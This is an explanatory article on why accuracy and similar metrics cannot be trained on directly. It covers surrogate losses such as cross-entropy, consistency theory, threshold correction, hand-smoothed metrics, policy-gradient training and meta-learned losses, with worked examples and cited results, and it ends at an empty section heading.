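# Meta-learning loss functions to optimise metrics that cannot be differentiated

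## Why accuracy cannot be trained on directly, and what a learned loss does

In loss function learning, an automated procedure, rather than a person, finds the function that a neural network minimises during training. Training follows the slope of this function, but accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, has no slope to follow. Practitioners therefore train on a substitute, most often cross-entropy, and check the accuracy afterwards. A learned loss is meant to be a better substitute.

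### Models, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Together, the parameters are written as θ. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one score for each possible label. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the network predicts the label with the highest probability.

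Training begins with arbitrary parameter values and a collection of examples with known labels. A loss function L takes the network's outputs and the right labels and returns one number, which is high when the outputs are bad. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), lists one slope per parameter: how fast the loss rises or falls when that parameter moves a little and the others stay put. Gradient descent nudges every parameter in its downhill direction, computes the slopes afresh, and repeats:

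θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The update depends on the loss only through its slope, so a loss with zero slope does not change θ, however badly the network performs.

A performance metric measures how well the finished network does, ideally on examples it did not train on. Accuracy, for example, is the share of examples the network predicts correctly.

### Why accuracy gives no gradient

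*EXACT* (Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2022) uses a problem small enough to work through by hand. The model has a single parameter, a threshold b, and labels a number positive if it is at least b and negative otherwise. The three examples are −0.25 and 0, whose correct label is negative, and 0.25, whose correct label is positive. Any threshold above 0 and up to 0.25 gets all three right.

As b increases, accuracy is 33% until b passes −0.25, 67% until it passes 0, 100% until it passes 0.25, and 67% after that. The graph is flat except at these three jumps, where the slope is undefined. If training starts at b = 0.5, moving b to 0.49 or 0.51 changes no label, so accuracy stays at 67% and the slope is zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves b at 0.5, even though a threshold between 0 and 0.25 would give 100% accuracy.

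Adding parameters does not help. In *Lecture 1, Part 3*, a set of course notes on training classifiers, Grosse makes the same argument for a linear model with any number of weights. Unless an example sits exactly on the boundary between two labels, a small enough change to a weight changes no predictions, so every slope is zero. Other measures that count right and wrong labels, such as the F1 score, have the same problem.

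### Cross-entropy, and where it parts from accuracy

A surrogate loss is a differentiable function that stands in for a metric during training. The standard one for classification is cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p (natural logarithm) over the examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. An example's loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 11.5 when p is 0.00001, whereas the last two would count as equally wrong under accuracy.

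Those distinctions make the function trainable. In a two-class example, a model might give the true class a probability of only 0.0067. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the model's score then has a magnitude of about 0.99, so the example has a large effect on the weight updates. Grosse calculates that squared error, the standard loss for predicting quantities, has a slope there of only 0.0066, so the worst mistakes would hardly affect training.

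But because of the same distinctions, cross-entropy can rank models differently from accuracy. Suppose two models each classify three examples in a two-class task, where an answer is right if the model gives the true class a probability above 0.5.

| | Probability given to the true class | Accuracy | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.40 | 67% | 0.31 |

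Model A classifies all three examples correctly, but with low confidence. Model B misclassifies one example and is confidently correct on the other two. Training on cross-entropy favours B because its overall loss is lower.

Every wrong answer in a two-class task has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so the error rate cannot exceed the mean cross-entropy divided by 0.69. For model B that limit is 45%, and the actual error rate is 33%. A model with a cross-entropy close to zero must therefore classify nearly everything correctly, but when a model cannot get that low, its accuracy can fall as its cross-entropy falls. This happens with the threshold model. Karpukhin and colleagues show that its cross-entropy is lowest at b = 0.7, where it classifies the positive example as negative. If training starts at b = 0.2, where all three labels are right, gradient descent moves the threshold out of the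 correct range, and the mean cross-entropy falls from 0.59 to 0.56 while accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. The example is somewhat contrived, since a second parameter to scale the scores would let the model fit all three points and push the loss toward zero. Large networks can usually do this on their training examples, but not on new ones.

*Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) named this gap the loss-metric mismatch, and later work has kept the term. The mismatch can be large. In 15 runs from *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) that adapted pretrained networks to a new task, mean cross-entropy on held-out data rose from a low of 0.900 to 2.555 later in training. Over the same period mean accuracy also rose, from 58.7% to 64.3%, and accuracy fell in only three runs. Stopping at the lowest loss would have left accuracy more than five points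 lower on average. This happens partly because training can inflate all the scores by the same factor, which changes no predictions but moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so each wrong answer adds more to the loss.

Language models can also become more accurate while their loss gets worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models whose scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving while their cross-entropy on held-out text rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting. A multiple-choice answer depends only on whether the right option has a lower cross-entropy than the others, and the gap between the right option and the others kept widening.

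Accuracy can also change while the loss barely changes. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained image classifiers from very small starting weights. Accuracy rose early, dropped sharply and recovered much later, and the early rise ended before the loss had visibly changed. They also proved that, for one synthetic task, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0% and returns to 100%. With larger starting weights, accuracy mostly rises steadily, so the effect is a poor guide to everyday training. But it shows that accuracy cannot, in general, be read off the loss curve.

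### Two demands on a loss

A loss closer to accuracy would not necessarily produce a better network. In the doctoral thesis *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, Raymond (2025) says that a loss has to encode the goal of the system and also train well. Raymond plots cross-entropy and the error rate for a simple classifier on synthetic data. Cross-entropy is smooth, but its minimum is at a different parameter value from the error rate's. The error rate has its minimum in the right place by definition, but its flat stretches make it useless for gradient descent.

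The demands conflict for a more basic reason than accuracy's lack of smoothness. Gradient descent needs a loss that rewards raising the probability of the true class from 0.00001 to 0.01, and accuracy does not reward this change. Any loss that does must give different values to some models with the same accuracy. Once the loss averages these differences over many examples, a gain in confidence on some of them can outweigh a wrong answer on another, as it did for model B.

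Attempts to smooth accuracy by hand have this problem too. İrsoy (2019), in *On Expected Accuracy*, tried the most direct version, which is the accuracy a model would have on average if it drew each label at random from its own probabilities. This equals the mean probability of the true class, and it has a gradient. But it still scores model B higher, by 0.79 to 0.51, and its slope for the badly wrong example above is about 0.0066, as weak as that of squared error. İrsoy found accuracy comparable to or better than with cross-entropy, but found the function difficult to optimise and went on to a modified, "leaky" form.

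Karpukhin and colleagues instead add random noise to the model's scores and maximise the probability that the true class still scores highest. On the three-point problem, this puts the threshold at 0.125 and classifies every point correctly. With too little noise the objective becomes a staircase again, and with too much the good solutions are smoothed away. The method therefore starts with a lot of noise and reduces it on a schedule, with further adjustments to keep the gradients in range. On ten tabular datasets, linear models trained this way had the best training accuracy, or tied for it, on nine. On test data they did so on six, against seven for an off-the-shelf logistic regression, so some of the closer fit to accuracy did not carry over to new examples. Karpukhin and colleagues also report gains for image networks.

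### Letting the metric choose the loss

A metric that cannot be differentiated can still be used to rank trained models, as when people save copies of a network during training and keep the one with the best score on validation data, meaning examples held back from training for such decisions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared choosing by a metric with choosing by a loss on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When training ran its full course, choosing by the metric often came at least as close to the best available test result as choosing by a loss. When the same score was also used to decide when to stop training, the metric could do worse, and no criterion was best in every case.

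Picking among saved copies leaves the path of training as it was. Loss function learning uses the same kind of ranking one level up, on the losses themselves. Give the loss some adjustable numbers of its own, φ, and write it L_φ. The problem then has two levels:

φ* = argmin over φ of M(θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) = argmin over θ of L_φ(θ)

"argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest, and M is the outer objective, such as the error rate on validation data. The inner loop is ordinary training, which takes the loss L_φ as given and finds the parameters θ*(φ) that minimise it. The outer loop evaluates the trained model on M and changes φ to improve the result.

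The threshold problem shows how this works. Let φ be a weight on the cross-entropy of the one positive example, so that φ = 1 is the ordinary loss, and let the outer loop try four values. (For simplicity the accuracy here is on the same three points.)

| φ | Threshold b after inner-loop training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 100% |
| 3 | −0.31 | 33% |

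The outer loop keeps φ = 2. This required no gradient of accuracy, because the inner loop trained each model using the gradient of a weighted cross-entropy, and the outer loop used accuracy only to compare the four trained models. A metric with no gradient can therefore guide training by determining which loss is chosen.

The table also shows that accuracy changes in steps as φ varies, just as it did with b, and stays the same between 1 and 1.5. But the search is now over φ, which may hold a dozen numbers, instead of θ, which may hold millions. Trial and error is feasible at that size, though every trial requires a training run. Most methods save time by cutting the inner loop short, which affects which losses they find. Raymond notes that scoring models after a few steps favours losses that make them learn fast, while scoring them later favours losses that lead to good final performance.

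Streeter (2019), in *Learning Effective Loss Functions Efficiently*, starts from the same two-level problem as Raymond and reaches much the same two requirements: training must be able to minimise the loss, and the resulting model must have low test error. The loss need not resemble the metric, because only the location of its minimum matters. Streeter fits a simple curve to a jagged graph of test error, and the curve that best matches the observed errors overall has its minimum well away from the best model. A curve that matches the slope of the error near the best model found so far does better. Streeter also proves that finding the best loss is NP-hard, even when the loss is only a weighted sum of fixed components, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore look for a good φ without guaranteeing that it is the best.

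### What the outer loop really optimises

M is often not the metric people care about. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so it can use accuracy directly. Raymond explains that methods that also follow a gradient in the outer loop mostly cannot, and must use a differentiable approximation or compute-heavy reinforcement learning instead. Raymond's own system typically uses cross-entropy as the outer objective for classification. Streeter's method accepts a metric with no gradient, but in the experiments on tuning a loss, Streeter used it to optimise cross-entropy on validation data because a gradient made the search faster.

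Meng and Pei (2026), in *Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics*, evolved a loss without training a classifier in the outer loop. Their search used invented predictions and rewarded candidate losses that were higher when the true class had a lower probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a 20-layer network reached 93.4% accuracy with the evolved loss and 91.3% with cross-entropy. The search rule did not involve accuracy, and cross-entropy already satisfies it perfectly, so a learned loss can evidently beat the standard one for reasons unrelated to matching the metric.

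Learning a loss still requires some outside measure of success. A process free to rewrite its own loss could set it to zero for every output, minimising the loss without learning the task. *Subjective functions* (2025) makes this point about learned objectives in general, and notes that existing methods avoid the problem by tying the outer loop to an objective measure of task performance.

The two-level search usually happens in its own phase, meta-training, where the outer loop finds φ on one or more tasks. In the next phase, meta-testing, the outer loop is switched off and the learned loss trains new models, as cross-entropy would. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, stress that this is convenient because nothing else in the training code has to change. Meta-testing should use new tasks, but many experiments use the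 same task for both phases. This is a legitimate way to get a better model for that task, but it is poor evidence that the loss will work on another.

### From the intended goal to the trained model

A mismatch can arise at each step from the intended goal to the metric, the learned loss and the trained model. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred, a model that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the cases a clinic is looking for, and improving the loss cannot fix a metric that rewards this. Raymond blames a badly specified goal on the people who specified it. The learned loss can drift from the metric, either because M was a stand-in or because the search fitted a quirk of the validation data. A loss that worked well in meta-training may also produce a worse model when used with a different network or on different data. The separate literature on AI alignment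 covers the whole gap between goal and model.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some keep a fixed loss such as cross-entropy, and can cite consistency theory, which gives conditions under which minimising a surrogate also minimises the error rate. Others train a second network to approximate the metric and then use that network's gradients; *Learning Surrogate Losses* (2019) takes this approach and dismisses evolutionary methods as too slow to be practical. Advocates of evolutionary methods reply that only a gradient-free search can score candidates on the real metric. Others differentiate through the training process itself, which makes the search for φ need much less computation but normally requires a smooth outer objective. The newest proposal is to have a language model write candidate losses as code and to keep the ones that train well.

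## The case for standard losses without meta-learning

Cross-entropy can be lower for the less accurate of two models, but this does not mean that practitioners need to search for a new loss. Under known conditions, minimising cross-entropy also minimises the error rate. Where those conditions fail, practitioners can adjust the model's decisions after training, derive a differentiable version of the metric by hand, or use the metric as a reward. None of these requires an outer loop that trains many models to compare losses.

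### What consistency guarantees

Cross-entropy failed in the threshold example because the model was too simple to express the right probabilities. Suppose that a more flexible model receives an input whose true probability of being positive is η, as when the same symptoms sometimes come with a disease and sometimes without it. If the model predicts a probability p, its average cross-entropy on that input is

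−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = η. A model that minimises the loss at every input therefore predicts "positive" exactly where η is above one half, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes.

In 2006 the statisticians Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe turned this argument into an inequality that also covers models short of the minimum. Their paper, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, deals with two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1. The model outputs a score f(x) and predicts its sign, so the margin m = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. The surrogate loss φ(m) depends only on the margin. Write R for the error rate, R_φ for the average surrogate loss, and a star for the lowest value that any function at all could reach. Then

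ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

where ψ is a function that follows from the choice of φ. The right side is the excess loss, and the left side contains the excess error. If ψ is zero only at zero, driving the excess loss to zero drives the excess error to zero too, and the loss is "consistent" with the error rate.

| Loss | φ(m) | ψ(t) | Most excess error possible at an excess loss of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
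| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | t | 2 percentage points |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | about 20 points |
| Logistic (two-class cross-entropy) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | at least t²/2 | about 20 points |

Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex loss φ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at m = 0 and its slope there is negative, so that moving a borderline example toward its correct side lowers the loss. All three losses in the table meet this condition.

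The guarantee also holds for more than two classes and for metrics other than accuracy. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) brings together results showing that softmax cross-entropy is consistent with accuracy and with top-k accuracy (whether the right label is among the k highest-scoring ones). The results also cover discounted cumulative gain, a measure of ranking quality that gives the most weight to the top of the list, when each item is either relevant or not. Consistency holds in each case because the loss is at its minimum at the true probabilities, and softmax keeps the scores in the same order as the probabilities.

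Minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable in general, even for linear models. In 2009 Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra published a proof that, for datasets on which some linear classifier gets, say, 99% of the labels right, the general problem of finding one that gets even 51% right is NP-hard. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, note that the difficulty also applies to metrics such as F1, whereas minimising a convex surrogate over a convex set of models takes only polynomial time.

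The hardness result also limits the surrogates. Minimising a convex loss over linear models is fast, so it must produce a poor classifier on some of those datasets, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. This is consistent with the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues, which compares the model with the best function of any kind, because a linear model may perform much worse than that function.

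### Where the guarantee runs out

Real training uses a limited set of models and a limited amount of data. Mao and colleagues prove bounds for the class of models in use, but these include an extra term for how far the class falls short, which is hard to estimate in realistic cases. The bounds also become tight only when data are plentiful relative to the model's complexity, and large neural networks usually have far too little data for that.

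A consistent loss can also train badly. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, sets the probability of low-scoring classes to exactly zero. Pu and colleagues prove that its loss has the same top-k and ranking guarantees as cross-entropy. But a wrong class with zero probability contributes no gradient, and they find this hinders training.

A loss can be consistent with two metrics that move in opposite directions during training. A second paper, *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026), gives the example of a recommender system that gets better at ordering items far down its list while its top results get worse. The area under the ROC curve, which counts every pair of items equally, goes up, while measures that concentrate on the top of the list go down. A perfect model would maximise both kinds of measure, but training stops well before the model is perfect.

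So the theory explains why cross-entropy is a safe default, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy is the best loss for a given network and dataset. The practical argument for keeping it depends more on how easily people can correct the outputs of a model trained with it.

### Correcting the decision after training

In the threshold example, lowering b from 0.70 to 0.20 after training gets all three points right, without the four training runs that the outer loop needed.

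The same idea handles mistakes with unequal costs. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability q of having pneumonia, and the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that pneumonia really does occur in a share q of such patients. Calling the patient ill risks a false alarm with expected cost (1 − q) × C_FP, and calling the patient healthy risks a missed case with expected cost q × C_FN. The first is cheaper when

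q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the doctor should act on any probability above 1%. A hospital that weighs the two errors differently can use the same trained model with a different threshold.

The right threshold on predicted probabilities also maximises F1. F1 equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of predicted positives and actual positives. Labelling one more example positive, when it has probability q of being positive, adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2q is larger than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best achievable F1. If the best achievable F1 is 0.6, the model should label every example with q above 0.3 as positive.

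Changing the classification threshold can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*, Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on credit card data, using a weighted cross-entropy that emphasised the rare positive cases. The network's F1 on test data was 0.295 with the usual threshold of 0.5, and 0.772 with the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training data.

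### When training on the real costs backfires

It might still seem better to put the costs into the loss, so that the network learns what matters to the people who will use it. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this assumption and found that it failed. They compared two ways of serving a decision-maker for whom one class counts 99 times as much as any other. In weighted training, each example of that class had 99 times the weight in the cross-entropy. In the alternative, the network trained on ordinary cross-entropy, and a formula then adjusted its probabilities:

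adjusted p_y = w_y q_y / (sum of w_k q_k over all classes k)

Here q_y is the network's probability for class y and w_y is that class's weight. The formula gives the output that would minimise the weighted loss if the probabilities q were correct.

In one application, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single diagnosis or "no finding", and a 121-layer network pretrained on everyday photographs. They ran the comparison separately for four conditions, and once more with each class weighted by the inverse of its frequency. The other application used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a pretrained vision transformer. They emphasised the class that was hardest for the network to classify, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They trained every version five times and scaled the weights so that both methods started from the same expected loss.

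The table gives test results averaged over the five runs. Lower is better for the weighted loss. Utility counts right answers by their weight, so higher is better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
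| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ordinary training with a later adjustment had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every case, even though weighted training directly minimised that loss. The gap ranged from 1.4% for infiltration to 27% for cats. In every case except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. For pneumonia, the adjusted network was ahead at every stage of training in every run. Without the adjustment, ordinary training did significantly worse than weighted training by the weighted measures.

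Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things a loss does. It determines what the network should output given what it has learned and, through the gradient, what the network learns. The 99-to-1 weights get the outputs right. In a two-class version of the problem, when the evidence makes pneumonia 10%, 50% or 90% likely, the best outputs are 92%, 99% and 99.9% respectively. But those outputs are so close together that learning to distinguish the three situations reduces the loss only slightly.

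For example, suppose half the images in a group show pneumonia, and a model learns a feature that splits the group into two halves, one with a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 10% chance. If the class weights sum to one, learning this feature lowers the average loss by 0.184 with equal weights, but by only 0.009 with weights of 99 to 1. The unequal weights therefore give gradient descent a much shallower slope to follow toward the feature. Scaling up all the weights does not help, because in practice a smaller learning rate would offset the change.

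The result has limits. The differences in utility are much smaller than those in the loss, and in two of the seven rows there is none. Almost all the tests use the same extreme ratio. The theory also allows the opposite result, because the weighted loss is steeper at probabilities near 0 and 1, so weighted training could do better on tasks where the early learning is very easy. Three of the four economists had earlier treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no problem and found a small effect in the same direction. Even so, the experiments are a direct counterexample to the idea that a loss closer to the real objective must give a better model, since the weighted loss was smooth and convex and contained the decision-maker's exact costs.

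### When moving the threshold is not enough

Changing the threshold moves the cutoff between positive and negative, but it does not change how the model ranks the examples. If the model is too simple to match the true probabilities, the best ranking for F1 may differ from the one that cross-entropy produces. Mao and colleagues show this with a linear classifier on two-dimensional data. The best boundary for a variant of F1 that favours precision is not parallel to the boundary from ordinary training, so shifting the threshold cannot turn one into the other.

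Mao and colleagues' own method, METRO, uses the metric during training. F1 is a ratio N/D. If F* is the best value that any model in the class can reach, then N − F*D is at most zero for every model and equals zero only for the best one. Maximising the ratio is therefore the same as maximising N − F*D, which is an ordinary average over examples with a fixed weight for each kind of outcome. They replace that average with a logistic surrogate. F* isn't known in advance, so they train a model for each of a range of values and keep the one with the best F1.

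Mao and colleagues tested METRO on pairs of classes from three image collections, using a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the average F1 was 0.900 for ordinary training, 0.904 with a tuned threshold, 0.919 for an older method that tunes both a class weight and a threshold, and 0.936 for METRO. On a pair from CIFAR-100, METRO scored 0.941 and the older method 0.934, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.971 and 0.968. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested more imbalanced data, where F1 matters most.

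These gains appear to conflict with the findings of Autor and colleagues, but the costs involved are very different. When the best F1 is about 0.94, the matching threshold is 0.47, so F1 weights the two kinds of mistake almost equally. A cost ratio of 99 to 1 distorts the gradient far more. METRO's advantage may also come partly from the constant it adds to its costs to keep them from going negative. As a side effect, even a right answer has a cost, which stops the loss from pushing scores toward infinity. Label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels) works in much the same way, and this effect might help with any metric.

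### Smoothing a metric by hand

Some metrics, such as average precision, depend on a whole ranking and have no threshold to adjust. Average precision is a standard measure for image search, where the system ranks every item in a collection by its similarity to a query. For each relevant item, precision is the share of relevant items among those ranked at or above it, and average precision is the mean of these values. If the only two relevant items rank first and third, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

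Finding an item's rank means counting how many other items have a higher similarity. Each comparison contributes 1 if s_j − s_i is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the count has no useful gradient. In 2020 Brown and colleagues, in *Smooth-AP*, replaced this step with a sigmoid curve:

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_j − s_i)/τ))

The temperature τ sets how gradual the curve is. Suppose a relevant item has a similarity of 0.60 and an irrelevant item ranks above it at 0.70. With τ = 0.1, the comparison contributes 0.73 instead of 1. If the relevant item's similarity rises to 0.65, the contribution falls to 0.62, so training has a usable gradient. With τ = 0.01, the contribution falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993, which is closer to the true count, but the slope is almost zero.

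*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) introduces a successor, gSAP, that reduces this trade-off. Smooth-AP ranks the items separately for each query, while gSAP ranks all pairs of queries and items in one list. In a test batch of 1,000 images, this raises the number of comparisons per relevant pair from about a thousand to about a million. At a temperature of τ = 0.0001, only about 0.04% of comparisons still have a useful slope. Smooth-AP then has fewer than one useful comparison per relevant pair and training stalls, while gSAP has more than 150 and trains as well as it does at higher temperatures.

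The single list is also useful in practice, because a system that must decide whether two photographs show the same product usually applies one similarity threshold to every query, so similarity scores must be comparable across queries. On photographs of products, gSAP and the older loss had the same average precision per query, 72.9%, but gSAP raised global average precision from 57.0% to 58.9%. On photographs of plants and animals, it raised global average precision from 27.8% to 31.6%. With one threshold set for 90% precision on these plant and animal photographs, recall was 3.0% with gSAP and 0.7% with the older loss.

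The improvement on products is in the property that the new loss adds, not in the one both losses share, which is good evidence that a well-derived surrogate can improve the metric it was designed for. The loss also did well on a metric other than its own. When the researchers used it to continue training CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, accuracy on the ImageNet photographs reached 61.8%, compared with 60.7% with CLIP's original loss, a form of softmax cross-entropy.

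Other hand-made approximations have been less dependable. Peng and colleagues compared a smoothed F1 with other methods on four datasets. Its test F1 was the highest of any method on bone X-rays, at 0.701, and the lowest on eye images, at 0.415. They also describe a toy problem where the goal is the highest possible recall (the share of positives found) with a precision of at least 0.9. The true precision can reach that level, but a moderately smoothed version never gets above 0.8, so the optimiser finds no solution even though one exists.

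Smoothing a metric can still leave its gradient at zero. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that predict quantities such as travel times, which a solver then uses to choose a plan. The metric is regret, which is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one. Small changes in the predictions usually leave the plan the same, so earlier researchers added a quadratic term to make it vary smoothly. Mandi and colleagues show that with the usual light smoothing, the plan still stays constant over large regions, where the gradient is zero. Training on an older hand-designed surrogate, a convex upper bound on regret, led to better decisions than training on the smoothed regret.

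### Rewriting a metric exactly

Peng and colleagues avoid approximation by giving every training example i an extra variable s_i between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's decision on that example. They can then write precision, recall and F1 in terms of these variables, with no jumps. What remains is to make each s_i agree with the network, so that it is 1 when the network's output a is above the threshold t and 0 when it is below. They prove that this holds exactly when

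s + max(0, s + a − 1 − t) − max(0, s + a − t) = 0

as long as a is not equal to t. Take t = 0.5 and a = 0.3, so that the right decision is s = 0, and the left side is indeed 0. With s = 1 it is 0.2, and it shrinks as a rises toward 0.5. A mismatch between s and the network therefore produces a gradient that moves the network's output, which the original yes-or-no rule could not do. The training procedure adds a penalty for every mismatch and raises the penalty in stages.

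The exact method had the best training F1 on all four datasets, including 1.000 on the credit card data, where no other method exceeded 0.85. Much of that lead disappeared on the test data. Weighted cross-entropy with an adjusted threshold had a test F1 of 0.772 on the credit card data, against 0.768 for the exact method, and 0.588 against 0.585 on the eye images. The exact method scored clearly higher on a collection of medical text, by 0.823 to 0.797, and on the bone X-rays, by 0.570 to 0.483, although the smoothed F1 scored higher than both there.

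The exact method is more useful when one measure must meet a target. On the medical text, with a target of 90% precision, it reached 87.6% precision on the test data and found 77% of the positives. Some rival methods met the target, but none of those found more than about 25% of the positives. For plain F1, the results are little reason to abandon cross-entropy and a tuned threshold.

### Treating the metric as a reward

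Reinforcement learning offers a way to train on a metric without smoothing or rewriting it. Let the model choose its answer at random according to its own probabilities, and let R(y) be the score of answer y. The average score is

J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y)

The probabilities change smoothly with θ even if R does not. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p,

∇J(θ) = Σ_y R(y) ∇p_θ(y) = Σ_y p_θ(y) R(y) ∇log p_θ(y)

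The last sum is an average over answers drawn from the model, so a program can estimate it by sampling answers, multiplying each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. This policy-gradient estimator doesn't need the gradient of R. The estimates are noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each R(y). This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log p zero.

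For accuracy, R is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The sum then has only one term, and J is just p, the probability of the true class. Averaged over the dataset, this is the expected accuracy that İrsoy tried to maximise directly. Its gradient is

∇p = p ∇log p

Cross-entropy follows ∇log p, so the reward version gives each example p times the weight it has under cross-entropy. An example with p = 0.01 gets a hundredth of the weight. The table shows the slopes with respect to the score of the true class.

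| Probability of the true class | Slope under cross-entropy, 1 − p | Slope under expected accuracy, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The low weight on very wrong answers can be useful when the labels contain errors, but it makes learning from scratch slow. Sampling slows it further, because a model with p = 0.01 has to draw about a hundred answers on average to get one reward. Ordinary classification does not require sampling, since the training data include the true label and the program can compute p exactly.

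The policy gradient makes more sense once a standard loss has brought the model to a reasonable level, and when the output is too complicated for a simple formula. In *Tuning Computer Vision Models with Task Rewards* (2023), Pinto and colleagues first trained vision models by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy, and then continued with the policy gradient, using rewards based on the task's own metric. For an object detection model, mean average precision rose from about 39% to about 54%.

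Developers now use the same estimator to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Cross-entropy is awkward here because many chains of reasoning can lead to the right answer, and the training data may contain only the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model rewarded mainly for correct final answers. DeepSeek sampled a group of answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Over training, the model went from solving 15.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition at the first attempt to solving 71.0%.

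DeepSeek's method also reduces the problem of small p. It divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which for a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the chance that a sampled answer is right. In a large group, this changes the weight on ∇log p from p to √(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.01, a question gets about a tenth of the weight it would have under cross-entropy, instead of a hundredth. Small groups still miss most of the signal, because a question contributes nothing when all its rewards are equal, and with 16 answers and p = 0.01 there is only a 15% chance that any of them is right.

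The success of these models shows that training on a metric without a gradient can work at very large scale with no learned loss. Their success depends on a reliable way to check answers. When the reward comes from another learned model, training can exploit that model's mistakes.

### How defenders of learned losses reply

Researchers who favour learned losses can accept the consistency theorems and still want to search for a loss. Many losses are consistent but train differently, as sparsemax and softmax do. A search could consider only consistent losses and pick the one that works best with a given network and amount of data. Meng and Pei's evolved loss, which beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, suggests that searching can improve on standard losses.

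They reply that later correction repairs only the last step, so it cannot recover information that the network never learned or turn a poor ranking into a good one. Mandi and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained purely for accurate predictions led to poor decisions when a solver used those predictions to choose a plan. The prediction errors were unavoidable, and some harmed the decisions much more than others. In such cases there may be no simple correction comparable to adjusting a threshold.

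Deriving a loss by hand takes expertise and has to be repeated for each metric. It is impossible if the metric is software or a human judgement with no formula, which is one reason some researchers train a network to copy the metric instead. The hand-derived methods also involve some search, such as METRO's outer loop to find a single number, F*. Defenders of standard losses can answer that this search takes only a handful of training runs, and that METRO comes with a proof of what it will find.

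The X-ray experiments are evidence against copying a decision-maker's costs into the loss, but they do not rule out meta-learning, because a learned loss does not have to resemble the metric. An outer loop that compared the trained networks after adjusting their outputs would have chosen the unweighted loss. The credit card result from Peng and colleagues is also a reason to compare learned losses with cross-entropy at a tuned threshold. A learned loss that beats cross-entropy only at the default threshold may be making a correction that moving the threshold could make with little extra computation.

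## The case for learning a differentiable copy of the metric

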